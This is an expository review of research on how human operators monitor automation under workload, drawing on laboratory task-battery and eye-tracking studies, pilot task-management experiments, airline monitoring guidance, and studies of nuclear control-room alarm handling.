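An operator who halves their checking in this way is making a sensible trade, even though failures now go unseen for 2 minutes on average instead of 1. An observer who still expected a check every 2 minutes, as in quiet periods, would call the same operator complacent. Fairly large differences in checking may not matter much, because the total penalty changes slowly near the best interval. When each look carries a penalty of 4, for example, an operator who checks every 8 minutes does no worse than one who checks every 2.

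However, the formula does not justify every reduction in checking. The best interval grows only with the square root of the burden of each check, so a check has to become four times as burdensome before it makes sense to check half as often. Someone who lengthened the interval from 2 minutes to 16 in this example would be checking far too rarely.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows how often the automation fails, that every check reveals any failure, and that the harm builds up steadily. It also doesn't specify whose interests to count. If the operator is responsible for production but the public is harmed by an accident, the checking interval that is best for the operator will be too long for the public.

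### Checking compared with an optimum

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to provide such a standard for the MATB. They assigned penalties to the ways participants could divide their attention, worked out which way had the lowest penalty, and compared it with data from an earlier experiment.

Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it less efficiently than the others did, which seems to suggest complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this doesn't fit complacency, presumably because complacent people should get worse, or at least no better, as they come to rely on the automation. The participants may just have been learning how to divide their time. Or they may have been complacent only in the early blocks and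 improved once they noticed failures.

In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. By contrast, the square-root formula calls for more frequent looks when failures are more frequent (a higher r). The MATB's time limits may explain this difference. In the 1992 experiment, a fault that the program missed corrected itself after ten seconds, so the harm did not keep building up. The outcome depended on whether the participant looked within those ten seconds.

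The high-reliability program left the participant two faults to catch in every ten minutes, with ten seconds to catch each, so a look at a random moment had a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. The low-reliability program left seven, which raised the chance to about 1 in 9. If the participant loses 60 points for missing a fault, each look is worth 2 points on average with the high-reliability program and 7 with the low-reliability one. If looking away from the other tasks loses 1 point, the best strategy with either program is to look every ten seconds and miss nothing. If it loses 4 points, looking is still worthwhile with the low-reliability program, but with the high-reliability program the participant does best never to look.

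Under these rules, a small rise in load can make a rational person go from perfect monitoring to none. That supports Moray and Inagaki's warning about reading too much into missed failures. But the same reasoning makes it hard to call the 1992 constant group rational. A look was worth 7 points to participants whose program was always unreliable, and an average of 4.5 to those whose program varied. The first group had more to gain from looking, yet it caught a smaller share of the failures. Rational choice would not explain this if each look lost both groups the same number of points.

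Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management, so the variable group's better monitoring did not seem to worsen its performance on the other tasks. If so, the constant group could have caught more failures without doing worse on those tasks. This is probably the strongest evidence that the constant group's monitoring was worse than it needed to be. It is not conclusive, because a study of 24 people could miss a small loss, and the variable group may have kept up its performance by working harder.

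The constant group might have been acting sensibly on a false belief that the program was reliable. Participants got feedback when they caught a failure, but a failure they missed corrected itself. Someone who noticed only two of the low-reliability program's seven failures in a block would have seen as many as someone who caught every failure of the high-reliability program. They would have had reason to trust the program and leave it alone, and would then have seen little to change their mind. Changing reliability may have broken this loop by making the program's behaviour harder to overlook. Researchers could test this by telling participants after each block how many failures they had missed.

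### Where people look when tracking is harder

Eye tracking lets researchers measure monitoring directly instead of inferring it from missed failures. Several experimenters have used it while varying the difficulty of the tracking task, which the 1993 experiments didn't do.

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) studied this with a tracking task and a gauge-monitoring task. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) report that Karpinsky's participants paid less attention to the gauges when tracking needed more frequent corrections. They tried to repeat the finding with 40 participants. Each did one 20-minute trial with slow drift, at about 17 seconds per cycle, and one with drift twice as fast.

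Sato and colleagues largely failed to repeat the earlier result. The share of time participants spent looking at the gauges did not differ substantially between the two trials. Participants did make relatively more eye movements from the gauges back to the tracking window when tracking was harder (46% against 41%), so they may have looked at the gauges only briefly each time. Their workload ratings hardly differed, at 51.7 for harder tracking and 49.8 for easier, on a scale from 6 to 126. Doubling the speed of the drift therefore raised taskload without clearly raising workload. Sato and colleagues suggest that the extra corrections mostly kept the hand busy and required little attention.

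*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) describes an experiment in which making a tracking task harder, by speeding up the movement, improved performance on a second task, with no significant change in tracking performance. Morrison and his colleagues inferred that participants had changed the way they tracked. If so, they switched to a less demanding method, as Sperandio's air traffic controllers did when traffic increased.

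Sato and colleagues got a clearer result in another experiment, which added a communication task as a third demand. Participants heard 4 or 16 spoken messages in 20 minutes and used a mouse to change a radio frequency as instructed. They looked less at the gauges when tracking was harder and more at the radio when messages were frequent. The third task may explain why load mattered here and not in the two-task experiment, since people with more to do have less attention to spare.

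Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, reanalysed the eye movements of 39 of these participants to see how regular they were. Total looking time doesn't measure regularity, because two people could each spend a third of their time on tracking, gauges and radio while one looked at them in a fixed order and the other jumped between them unpredictably.

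Cui and colleagues used two measures of randomness from information theory. Stationary entropy measures how widely a person's gaze is spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of looking at display i. For three displays, the value is 1.58 if a person looks at each equally and 0.57 if 90% of looks go to one display and 5% to each of the others. Transition entropy applies the same idea to the next move:

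H = −Σ pᵢ Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from display i to display j. The formula gives 0 for the person with the fixed order and 1 for someone who is equally likely to go to either of the other two displays.

| Condition | Spread of gaze (stationary entropy) | Randomness of moves (transition entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tracking | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Hard tracking | 0.58 | 0.19 |
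| 16 messages | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 4 messages | 0.58 | 0.19 |

When tracking was harder, people concentrated their gaze and moved it more predictably. They were much less likely to look away from tracking, but once they were looking at the gauges, they were about as likely as before to look away. These figures come from the same trials in which people looked less at the gauges, so they add detail to that result but don't independently confirm it.

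Cui and colleagues interpreted the lower entropy as a sign that people under load checked the automation more systematically. It could equally mean that they were absorbed in tracking and seldom looked at anything else. Entropy alone can't identify a person's control mode, because an operator who follows a routine, as in tactical control, and one who fixates on the most pressing task would both have low scores.

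More frequent messages had the opposite effect and made gaze more scattered. Under COCOM, this could be explained by people looking at the radio reactively, each time a message prompted them. Cui and colleagues think it more likely that people learned to expect interruptions and began checking the radio in advance. One of their reasons is that 12 extra 30-second messages could hardly affect a measure taken over 20 minutes. But those messages total 6 minutes, or 30% of the trial.

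Their other reason is that reactive looks at the radio would be predictable and so would lower transition entropy. Someone who heard the messages could predict those looks, but the formula uses only the sequence of looks, in which a jump to the radio at an unexpected moment appears random. Reactive monitoring could therefore have produced the same scores. The researchers could settle this by checking whether people looked at the radio shortly before messages or only after them.

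The automation in these eye-tracking experiments also failed differently from the 1993 program. In the 2019 trials, it lit a red warning 20 times, 14 correctly and 6 as false alarms, and never missed a fault. Participants could wait for the red light without missing a fault, and needed to look at the gauges only to check whether the warning was true. Looking at the gauges less often would do little harm under these conditions, which may be why Sato and colleagues found no substantial evidence that harder tracking raised error rates. Their results show where people look under load, but not whether they would catch a fault that the automation failed to flag.

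### Conflicting results on trust

Merritt and colleagues point out that other tasks can draw people's attention away from automation even when their trust in it is low. They also cite an experiment in which people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively.

Karpinsky's experiment seems to be a case of this. Participants trusted the automation less and looked at it less when tracking was harder, though the automation was right 70% of the time in both conditions. Two explanations have been proposed, which differ in whether trust or looking falls first. The first is that load lowers trust, and people then pay less attention to warnings they don't believe. The second is that load leaves people less time to watch the automation, so they misjudge how well it is doing and trust it less.

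How automation fails may affect whether distrust leads operators to check it more or less. An operator who distrusts a program has a reason to watch it more if it handles faults itself and sometimes misses one, but a reason to ignore it if it mainly gives false alarms.

Sato and colleagues wondered whether Karpinsky's participants had neglected the automation because nothing was at stake. They falsely told half of their own participants that anyone who performed badly would have to repeat the experiment. Averaged over both groups, trust did not change with load. Ratings of how well the automation performed were higher with hard tracking than with easy tracking among participants who had heard the threat (48.5 against 45.2), but lower among the others (42.8 against 46.3).

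The title of their paper overstates the first of these results by presenting it as a general finding. The data were 4.6 times as likely if the threat changed the effect of load as if it didn't, which is moderate support. For the rise within the threatened group alone, the figure was only 1.9. Hard tracking barely affected workload ratings, so the experiment provides little evidence about trust under high workload. The threat didn't measurably change where people looked.

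Answers to questionnaires may be a poor guide to what people do with automation. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems when busy. Attitudes towards monitoring correlated with the answers (−0.42 with low levels of checking), while an older questionnaire, mostly about trust in machines, did not predict them significantly. But the answers were about imagined situations, and someone who values careful monitoring may say they would check every few minutes and then not do so.

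*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) compared trust with behaviour in 17 military aviators. They flew four trials on a version of the MATB in which they could hand any of four tasks to automation that was 70% or 90% reliable, either on their own initiative or when the system prompted them. Neither their general trust in technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. The experiment was small enough to have missed a modest relationship, but it did find that the aviators handed over tracking and fuel management most readily and were more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload as higher.

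Ranes and colleagues recorded when aviators used the automation but not where they looked. The records would therefore be the same whether an aviator who handed over a task under load then watched it closely or forgot about it. Each additional 10% of the time with automation engaged was associated with an improvement of about one point in the task score but not with lower workload ratings, possibly because aviators must still supervise the tasks they hand over.

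## Airline pilots and the tasks they drop in busy periods

Airline pilots learn that when they can't do everything, they should fly the aircraft first, then navigate, then communicate, and then manage its systems. Pilots who keep to this order under pressure can be expected to drop minor tasks and keep watching the flight path. Many participants in the gauge-monitoring experiments had only the experimenter's instructions to help them judge what mattered.

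Pilots don't always keep to the intended order of priority among their tasks. *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (Iani and Wickens, 2004) describes the 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades, in which an airliner's crew were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear indicator that they didn't notice the plane slowly descending. An accident like this doesn't show how often the order fails or what else pilots neglect when they are busy, so researchers have studied these questions in flight simulators.

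### What pilots gave up

In *Strategic Workload Management and Decision Biases in Aviation* (1994), Mireille Raby and Christopher Wickens had 30 pilots fly three simulated approaches at low, medium and high workload. They raised workload by adding time pressure and radio communication. Besides controlling the aircraft, the pilots had discrete tasks, which other people had ranked by priority. The National Academies' chapter *Strategic Task Management*, on how crews cope with sudden increases in work, describes a 1989 report by Raby, Wickens and Marsh, probably on the same experiment.

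As workload rose, pilots spent more time on the high-priority discrete tasks and less on the lowest-priority ones. This was orderly task shedding, but they also controlled the aircraft less accurately, even though they are trained to put flying first. Some of that lost accuracy may have been a reasonable trade, since a slightly larger altitude error is harmless within safe limits. If the extra radio calls counted as high-priority tasks, pilots may have spent more time on those tasks because there were more calls to answer.

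Workload did not change how well pilots timed the discrete tasks. This fits poorly with COCOM, which implies that people plan less as time runs short. Iani and Wickens cite Hart and Wickens (1990), who concluded that people manage tasks proactively when workload is low and reactively when it is high, which fits COCOM better. Perhaps Raby and Wickens's pilots planned little to begin with, since they left out low-priority tasks or did them less accurately rather than moving them into quieter periods.

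The better pilots did their discrete tasks earlier in the flight and switched between activities more often. Doing tasks early leaves time for whatever comes later, and switching often keeps any activity from going unattended for long. But a pilot who finds the flying easy has more time for both, so skill may have produced the good timing rather than the other way round.

Segal and Wickens (1990) gave licensed pilots tasks at three levels of priority in a simulated low-level helicopter flight. According to the National Academies chapter, the pilots maintained their performance on the top priority, flying, during busy periods. They solved spatial problems, the middle priority, less accurately but did not postpone them, and they skipped many of the keyboard entries, the lowest priority. They did not reschedule the lower-priority tasks around the busy periods even when the researchers let them,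 and they tended to put off tasks they could have done early in the flight.

Some of the pilots knew in advance when the workload would change. According to the chapter, they did better on many parts of the job, but Iani and Wickens cite the same experiment as showing that advance knowledge had no effect on performance. The disagreement matters for any remedy that relies on planning ahead. Forecasts can also do harm, according to the chapter, if they are unreliable or distract pilots from the present state of the aircraft.

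The pilots in both experiments controlled the aircraft themselves, so their instruments soon showed when they needed to correct their altitude. A pilot monitoring an autopilot may get no such prompt.

### Staying with a task or leaving it

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, built a model of how people choose between tasks they cannot do at the same time. They call it strategic task overload management (STOM), though "strategic" here doesn't refer to Hollnagel's control mode. In the model, a person works on one task while others wait. At each decision, the person either stays with the current task or switches, and if switching, chooses which waiting task to take up.

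Four attributes make a waiting task attractive: high priority, interest, ease and salience, which means that something such as a ringing phone calls attention to the task. Interest and priority also make people stay with a task they have begun, but salience can't, because people need no reminder of a task they are already doing.

To estimate how strong these preferences are, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 31 experiments. On average, people stayed with their current task 60% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. Given an easier and a harder task, they chose the easier one 63% of the time, plus or minus 5 percentage points. For the other attributes, there was enough evidence to support the direction of the effect but not to give it a numerical weight. Only three studies dealt with priority. In one, the Raby and Wickens experiment, priority affected how long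 pilots stayed with a task but not necessarily whether they switched to it. If that holds generally, giving a check high priority protects it from being dropped only once the pilot has started it.

An invented case shows what the attributes imply for monitoring. During a descent, the controller changes the runway, and the flight computer displays a message asking for the new one. The autopilot is also about to level the aircraft off at its cleared altitude, and the pilot should check that it does, but nothing on the flight deck will prompt the check. The table gives each attribute a rating from 1 to 5. In the original version of the model, a waiting task's attractiveness is priority + interest + salience − difficulty, all weighted equally.

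| Waiting task | Priority | Interest | Salience | Difficulty | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the new runway | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Check the level-off, no prompt | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Check the level-off, after a chime | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

The silent check scores slightly lower than the competing task, even though it is more important and easier. If priority has no influence, the competing task leads by 5 to 2. A chime 1,000 feet before the level-off puts the check ahead whether or not priority affects the choice, so the designer of the alert affects the choice more than the pilot's training does.

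Once the pilot has started typing, the preference for staying also makes him less likely to switch to the check. The size of this effect depends on how often people decide whether to stay or switch, which is a weak point of the model. Wickens and colleagues took 0.7 seconds as the shortest time on a task, based on data from Raby and Wickens. If a pilot reconsiders every 0.7 seconds and stays 60% of the time, he will leave the keyboard after less than 2 seconds on average. To have an even chance of typing for a whole minute, he would have to choose to stay more than 99% of the time. The 60% figure therefore can't explain crews who fixate on one problem for minutes. It comes largely from laboratory studies of short, simple tasks, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is unclear and that many of the studies did not truly overload anyone.

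### Testing the model

In Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg's *Workload overload modeling*, participants could switch freely between the four tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They consistently favored easier tasks. Interest and salience affected their choices less, and priority hardly at all. By contrast, in a study by Colvin (2000), cited by Iani and Wickens, a task's importance strongly affected what pilots did. Priority may have mattered more to the pilots because they have years of practice in ranking tasks.

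In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues tested the model on two spacecraft tasks. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm with an astronaut attached, and also monitored a life-support system that occasionally developed a leak or a stuck valve. Some steered the arm by hand. Others had an autopilot to steer it, but still managed the arm's speed and cameras and watched for hazards. Everyone had to stop the arm whenever life support needed more than a glance, so they did the tasks one at a time. A decision aid diagnosed the faults in the first six trials but, without warning, offered no diagnosis in the seventh.

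Participants looked at the life-support display less when they steered the arm by hand than when the autopilot steered it. They also looked at it less while the system ran normally than while they were repairing a fault (p < 0.01 for both). During repairs, people with the autopilot spent 73% of their time on the display when the aid worked and 83% when it didn't. Manual work thus drew attention away from monitoring the system while it ran normally, as the level-off example would suggest.

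The model itself did less well. To match the results, the researchers left out priority and reversed the sign of difficulty, so that harder tasks became more attractive. The revised formula, interest + salience + difficulty, accounted for 96% of the variation across eight conditions. But they had revised it to fit those same eight results, and two pairs of conditions had identical ratings, so it made only six different predictions. They also estimated the difficulty of the last repair from an earlier analysis instead of asking participants to rate it. A formula of this kind can therefore describe the data, but the close fit is not evidence that anyone could have predicted them. The experiment was also not a fair test of priority, because the researchers had told everyone that the two tasks were equally important.

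Reversing the sign of difficulty would turn the level-off check's ease from an advantage into a disadvantage. The runway entry would then score 11, and the check only 4 without the chime or 8 with it. *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues, 2016) gives a version that keeps both tendencies. People prefer easy tasks when they choose what to start, but they are less likely to leave a difficult task once they are doing it. On this account, a pilot between tasks may well make a quick check, but one in the middle of reprogramming the computer probably won't.

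A good moment to switch tasks is when the current one can safely wait. In *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks and Switching Choices*, Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg counted a switch away from the battery's tracking task as well timed if the drifting circle was close to the centre and not moving away, and badly timed if it was far off and getting farther. Participants also took a test of executive control, which measured how well they ignored distracting arrows. Among 49 people, scores were not significantly related to how often they switched. In an analysis of the 27 people who did the harder tracking, those with better executive control made more well-timed switches.

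That may help explain why Raby and Wickens's better pilots switched more often without losing control of the aircraft. However, Gutzwiller and colleagues counted switches without adjusting for how much time each person spent in each state. Someone who tracks well keeps the circle near the centre for longer, so they have more chances to switch at a good moment even if they ignore timing.

### A change in the weather

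Iani and Wickens tested whether pilots notice a silent change while flying. Forty instrument-rated pilots flew three curved approaches over mountains in a simulator. On the last approach, a storm on their map changed direction just before they had to choose between a short path to the airport and a longer detour. Half the pilots could learn of the change only from the map. The others also heard an air traffic controller warn of a thunderstorm on the shorter path.

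The pilots also used different displays. One showed the route as a tunnel of green boxes to fly through, and the other gave commands on a separate panel. The researchers thought the tunnel might hold pilots' attention so strongly that they missed the weather. Afterwards they asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change.

| Display | Noticed the change from the map alone | Noticed it with the controller's warning |
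|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 40% | 80% |
| Commands on a panel | 0% | 40% |

Pilots with the tunnel noticed the storm more often and flew more accurately, averaging 15 metres off the path compared with 203 metres without it. The tunnel probably made flying easy enough to leave attention for the map. This suggests that designers can improve monitoring by making the competing task easier, as well as by making what pilots monitor easier to notice.

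Each figure in the table comes from ten pilots and depends on what they remembered. The contrast also exaggerates the effect of salience alone, because the controller's warning told pilots what the problem was, while those with only the map had to work it out. Still, most of the pilots who had to find the storm themselves did not report seeing it move, even though it was on their path and they had a strong reason to care about it.

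### Missed checks on real flights

On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other, called the pilot monitoring, checks the first pilot's actions, talks to controllers and handles other tasks. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Key Dismukes and Ben Berman observed 60 airline flights from a spare seat on the flight deck and recorded 899 deviations from procedure, about 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were monitoring failures, 194 involved checklists and 314 involved other procedures.

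More than half of the monitoring failures (211) were callouts that a pilot made late or left out. A callout is a check spoken aloud at a set point, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its target altitude. In another 132 cases, pilots did not verify something they should have, and in 48 they did not watch the aircraft's state or position. The crews caught only 18% of all departures from procedure.

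These figures show that incomplete monitoring is common among professionals on ordinary flights, but not that busy periods cause it, because the observers did not compare error rates at measured levels of workload. The count depends on the airlines' own procedures, so an airline that requires more callouts gives its pilots more chances to miss one. The count also doesn't show whether a pilot missed a callout out of complacency or as a sensible trade-off. Dismukes and Berman cautioned against blaming such errors on careless pilots.

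An observer can notice when a pilot omits a callout but can't tell exactly where the pilot is looking. For *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens used an eye tracker to record where twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots looked during a one-hour scenario in a full simulator. The researchers designed the scenario to include several difficult events involving the automation.

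The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode labels. These short labels on the main flight display show what the automation is set to do, such as hold an altitude or climb to a new one. Pilots often failed to confirm a mode after selecting it, or to notice when the automation changed mode on its own. Sometimes they saw the label but did not understand what it meant for the aircraft's path. The researchers attributed these problems partly to displays that made the automation hard to observe and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding of its modes.

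The autopilot's mode determines what the aircraft will do next, while speed and altitude show only what it is doing now. If the autopilot isn't going to level off, a pilot who reads the mode label can find out a minute earlier than one who reads only the altimeter and notices when the aircraft passes the altitude. In Hollnagel's terms, mode labels are most useful for strategic checks, which look ahead, and pilots tended to omit these. However, Sarter and colleagues did not set out to vary workload, so lack of time may not be the cause. Pilots who don't fully understand the modes have less reason to look at the labels, even when they have time.

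### Planning the checks before the flight

*A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring*, published in 2014 by the independent Flight Safety Foundation, proposes that how often pilots monitor the flight path should depend on how vulnerable the aircraft is to leaving it. In steady cruise, pilots can check the path at a normal rate and do other work between checks. They should check more often when the aircraft is near the ground or about to turn, change speed or level off. Work unrelated to the flight path should be finished before these more vulnerable periods or wait until they are over.

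A rough calculation with invented figures shows why pilots should check altitude more often near a level-off than in cruise. Suppose a pilot needs to notice an altitude error before it reaches 300 feet. In cruise, a drift of 100 feet per minute takes 3 minutes to reach that limit. An aircraft that descends at 1,800 feet per minute and fails to level off takes 10 seconds. Entering a new runway and arrival route might take a pilot 90 seconds of looking down at the keyboard. A pilot in cruise could do this between two checks, but the last 1,000 feet before a level-off take only 33 seconds at that rate of descent, so a pilot who starts typing then could miss the entire manoeuvre.

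The guide turns part of strategic control into a procedure. Anticipating which moments will need close attention takes time and thought, and pilots have less of both when they need them most. If the airline has already identified the vulnerable periods, the pilot only has to recognise one and follow the rule. This is tactical control in Hollnagel's terms, although the timing of the checks reflects what someone anticipated earlier. It also takes much less work than Johnson's simulated strategic pilot did, who recalculated the time of every check during the flight.

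The rule addresses a weakness seen in the simulator experiments. Pilots in both the airport approaches and the helicopter flights dropped or degraded low-priority tasks in busy periods, though they might have done some of them earlier. A procedure that sets a time for those tasks could help, since pilots didn't reschedule them on their own. Raby and Wickens's better pilots did their tasks earlier, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that other pilots would improve by copying them.

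Some evidence suggests that pilots can learn to control their attention. According to the National Academies chapter, Daniel Gopher's work suggests that people who learn in the laboratory to divide their effort by priority carry the skill over to the cockpit. *Time-Interval Emphasis in an Aeronautical Dual-Task Context* (Froger, 2018) examines a remedy closer to the guide's, emphasising time intervals to keep pilots from becoming absorbed in a task. It addresses the concern that pilots of aircraft with electronic displays keep their attention inside the cockpit for too long. Timed looks out of the window resemble timed looks at the flight path, but the study doesn't test a schedule that changes with the phase of flight.

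Dismukes and Berman's observations suggest that a written rule is not enough to ensure that crews perform a check. The call at 1,000 feet before a level-off is already compulsory and tied to a vulnerable moment, yet callouts were the monitoring duty that crews most often missed or performed late. The guide's restriction on other work may therefore matter more than its monitoring rates, because it removes tasks that compete with the check. STOM supports a similar conclusion, because a pilot who has finished the runway entry has no half-completed task to stay with.

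Doing tasks early has risks. Rogers (1998) argues in *Thinking Ahead* that pilots who anticipate bottlenecks can do some tasks early and rehearse others, but might do so much in advance that they become bored and complacent later. He also warns that planning can distract them from something that needs immediate attention. Rogers calls his account speculative, and the second risk is smaller on an airliner because one pilot always attends to controlling the aircraft. Some tasks also can't be done early. If the controller changes the runway during the descent, the crew can't have entered the new one in cruise. They can prepare for likely changes, or ask for more room before the approach, as some crews in the Boeing 747 simulator did to give themselves time.

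To test the guide's method directly, researchers could randomly assign crews to ordinary training or to training in the method, then have them fly the same busy approach with an unannounced automation failure. An eye tracker would show whether crews trained in the method looked at the flight path more often in vulnerable periods, and the simulator would record how far the aircraft strayed before anyone intervened. Researchers would need both measures because Sarter and colleagues found that pilots can look at a mode label without understanding its implications.

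Official bodies have adopted monitoring as a procedure without waiting for such a test. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration included the duties of the pilot monitoring in Advisory Circular 120-71B, its guidance on standard operating procedures. *Enhancing Pilot Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), defines monitoring as actively seeking information to compare the actual state with the expected one, which excludes waiting for an alarm.

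IFALPA advises crews to plan ahead, identify likely peaks in workload and tell each other when they are approaching overload. It compares a pilot's capacity to an aircraft's flight envelope, with limits on both how much work the pilot can handle and how quickly that work can increase. The pilot monitoring has to watch both pilots' workload, which is difficult because, according to IFALPA, overloaded people are poor at recognising their own limits. A colleague may notice the problem sooner if he or she isn't overloaded too.

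The leaflet ties checks to particular threats as well as to the general demands of a flight. In one example, a crew expects a variable crosswind that could become too strong a tailwind during the landing. Before the approach, they agree that the pilot monitoring will pay extra attention to the tailwind and call out if it exceeds the aircraft's limit. In another, the crew also sets a maximum groundspeed and agrees to abandon the landing if they exceed that speed below a set height. The pilot monitoring then has one number to watch and a response already chosen, which leaves much less to decide during a busy approach.

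## Control-room crews and their alarms

When an airline crew agrees on a tailwind limit before the approach, it decides in advance what should catch its attention later. In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns studied how operators monitor a nuclear power plant that is running normally, and found that they make similar arrangements throughout a shift. Roth writes in *Finishing the Interface Design* that people commonly assumed normal operation was fairly placid and that monitoring it resembled a vigilance task, in which someone watches for a rare signal.

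*Operator monitoring during normal operations* draws on more than 200 hours of observing and interviewing 27 operators at two plants. The two control rooms used different technology, but operators in both had found active ways to make monitoring easier. They reduced meaningless changes on the panels, made important information stand out, and created information that the designers had not planned to provide.

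They did this partly by adjusting alarm set-points (the values at which alarms sound), creating reminders and asking colleagues to check things. Suppose a tank takes 40 minutes to fill. An operator who relies on memory has to check it several times. If she moves an alarm set-point to just below the full mark, she doesn't need to check again until the alarm sounds. A colleague out in the plant can tell her about a leak or a strange noise that no sensor detects.

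These arrangements take a little effort when there is time and save effort later, which is typical of strategic control. But if the operator forgets to restore the set-point, the next shift inherits an alarm that no longer means what the procedures specify. Carvalho (2006), writing about another nuclear control room, cites field research suggesting that so-called routine violations can be skilled operators' way of coping with complex situations. An adjusted set-point could be seen as a violation or as skilled coping, depending on whether the rest of the crew knows about it.

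The researchers then studied a third plant, with more automation and more computer displays. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) describes about 88 hours of observing 11 operators there. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* concludes that these operators regulated their workload to stay within their resources, much as Sperandio's air traffic controllers did. It also suggests that computer-based control rooms require operators to know more about the interface. An operator may see a gauge in passing on a hard-wired panel, where it stays in one place, but on a computer she has to know which page holds the value and call it up, often losing sight of another page.

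These field studies are good evidence that professionals plan their monitoring in ordinary conditions. The researchers did not control the workload or count missed faults, so the studies can't show how much crews still plan their monitoring when they get busy.

### What prompts an operator to look

The researchers distinguished knowledge-driven monitoring from data-driven monitoring. In knowledge-driven monitoring, the operator looks because of something she knows, such as a repair in progress or a change she expects. In data-driven monitoring, something on the displays attracts her attention, such as an alarm or a moving needle.

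Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, reports a similar list by Lisanne Bainbridge of how operators detect problems. They respond to an alarm, think of something to check, or happen to notice a problem while attending to something else. Only thinking of something to check is knowledge-driven.

Knowledge-driven monitoring resembles strategic control because the operator looks where she expects to need information. It also fits tactical control, since a routine round starts from a known procedure rather than a signal. In opportunistic control, most monitoring is data-driven. But the researchers' distinction applies to single looks, while a control mode describes how someone chooses actions over a period, so an operator can answer an alarm and still be in strategic control.

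When the tank alarm sounds, the operator's look at the tank is data-driven, although she planned it 40 minutes earlier. An observer who recorded only what came just before each look would mistake this for reactive monitoring. To identify her control mode, the observer would also have to know who arranged the prompt and why.

### Waiting for alarms or keeping a picture

Zwaga and Hoonhout argued for management by awareness, in which operators keep an up-to-date picture of the process, instead of operation by exception, in which they wait for alarms. They had already written about chemical plants in *Operator Behavior and Supervisory Control Systems in the Chemical Process Industry* (1993).

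There is a reasonable case for operation by exception. Stanton cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring tasks, and estimates that operators spend only about 10% of their time handling incidents. If alarms were reliable and rare, operators could use the rest of their time for other work instead of repeatedly checking for changes.

The main objection is that an operator who hasn't followed the process is badly prepared when an alarm sounds. *Fault management in supervisory control* states that people who intervene only in unusual situations lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next). They then perform worse in abnormal situations where time is short.

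An alarm reports only that a value has crossed a threshold, and the operator has to supply the meaning. Suppose that a fault will cause damage 10 minutes after its alarm and takes 5 minutes to fix. An operator who knows that a crew is working on the pump might interpret the alarm in 2 minutes, which leaves 3 to spare. One who has to find this out might need 6 minutes and would finish a minute too late. (These figures are invented.)

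Operators can also be wrong about the current state of a system. Neville Moray suggested in 1980 that operators who know a system better are less likely to discover an abnormal state. Stanton explains that experienced operators predict the current values from past ones and so fail to read them. An operator may therefore believe that she is managing by awareness when her picture of the system is out of date.

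Operators also use alarms to keep track of the system's state. In a 1980 field study that Stanton describes, Kortlandt and Kragt found that operators took few actions in response to alarm signals, and that most signals did not indicate danger. They concluded that the alarm panel was useful mainly for monitoring. If an operator doesn't act on a signal, a designer might see a failure to respond when she had noted the signal and found that it fitted what she expected.

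### From alarm to action

Stanton, who later led the study of gas-network teams, built a six-stage model of what operators do after an alarm, based partly on what control-room engineers told him. A busy period can interfere with each stage.

| Stage | What the operator does | What can go wrong in a busy period |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Notices the alarm | The alarm distracts her from something more important |
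| Accept | Acknowledges it, usually silencing the sound | She presses the key without reading the message |
| Analyse | Decides whether to ignore it, watch, try a quick correction or investigate | Linked alarms make causes hard to tell from effects |
| Investigate | Looks for the cause | She stays with one fault while others wait |
| Correct | Acts on the plant | She takes a mistaken action after paying too little attention earlier |
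| Monitor | Checks whether the action worked | She expects a normal value and misreads an abnormal one |

Operators skip stages for some alarms. In a routine incident, they ignore the alarm, watch the situation or clear the alarm with a quick correction. Stanton calls an incident critical when operators have to investigate its cause. Even when engineers suspect that an alarm needs investigating, they may first try to clear it to see what happens.

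In Stanton's example, an operator is setting up equipment when an alarm indicates that a pump has overheated. The pump might be faulty, the vessel that feeds it might be empty, the pipe might be blocked or leaking, or someone might have left a valve closed. Stopping the pump would protect it and clear the alarm. If the valve is closed, opening it would also let the tank fill as planned. An operator with several other alarms waiting has good reason to stop the pump without finding the cause. This could be opportunistic control or a sensible way to gain time, depending on whether she means to look for the cause later.

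Stanton assumed that these activities are separate from normal operation. This assumption simplifies the analysis but fits poorly with Kortlandt and Kragt's finding that operators used alarms for everyday monitoring. It also downplays what the operator knew before the alarm sounded, which affects how quickly she can analyse it.

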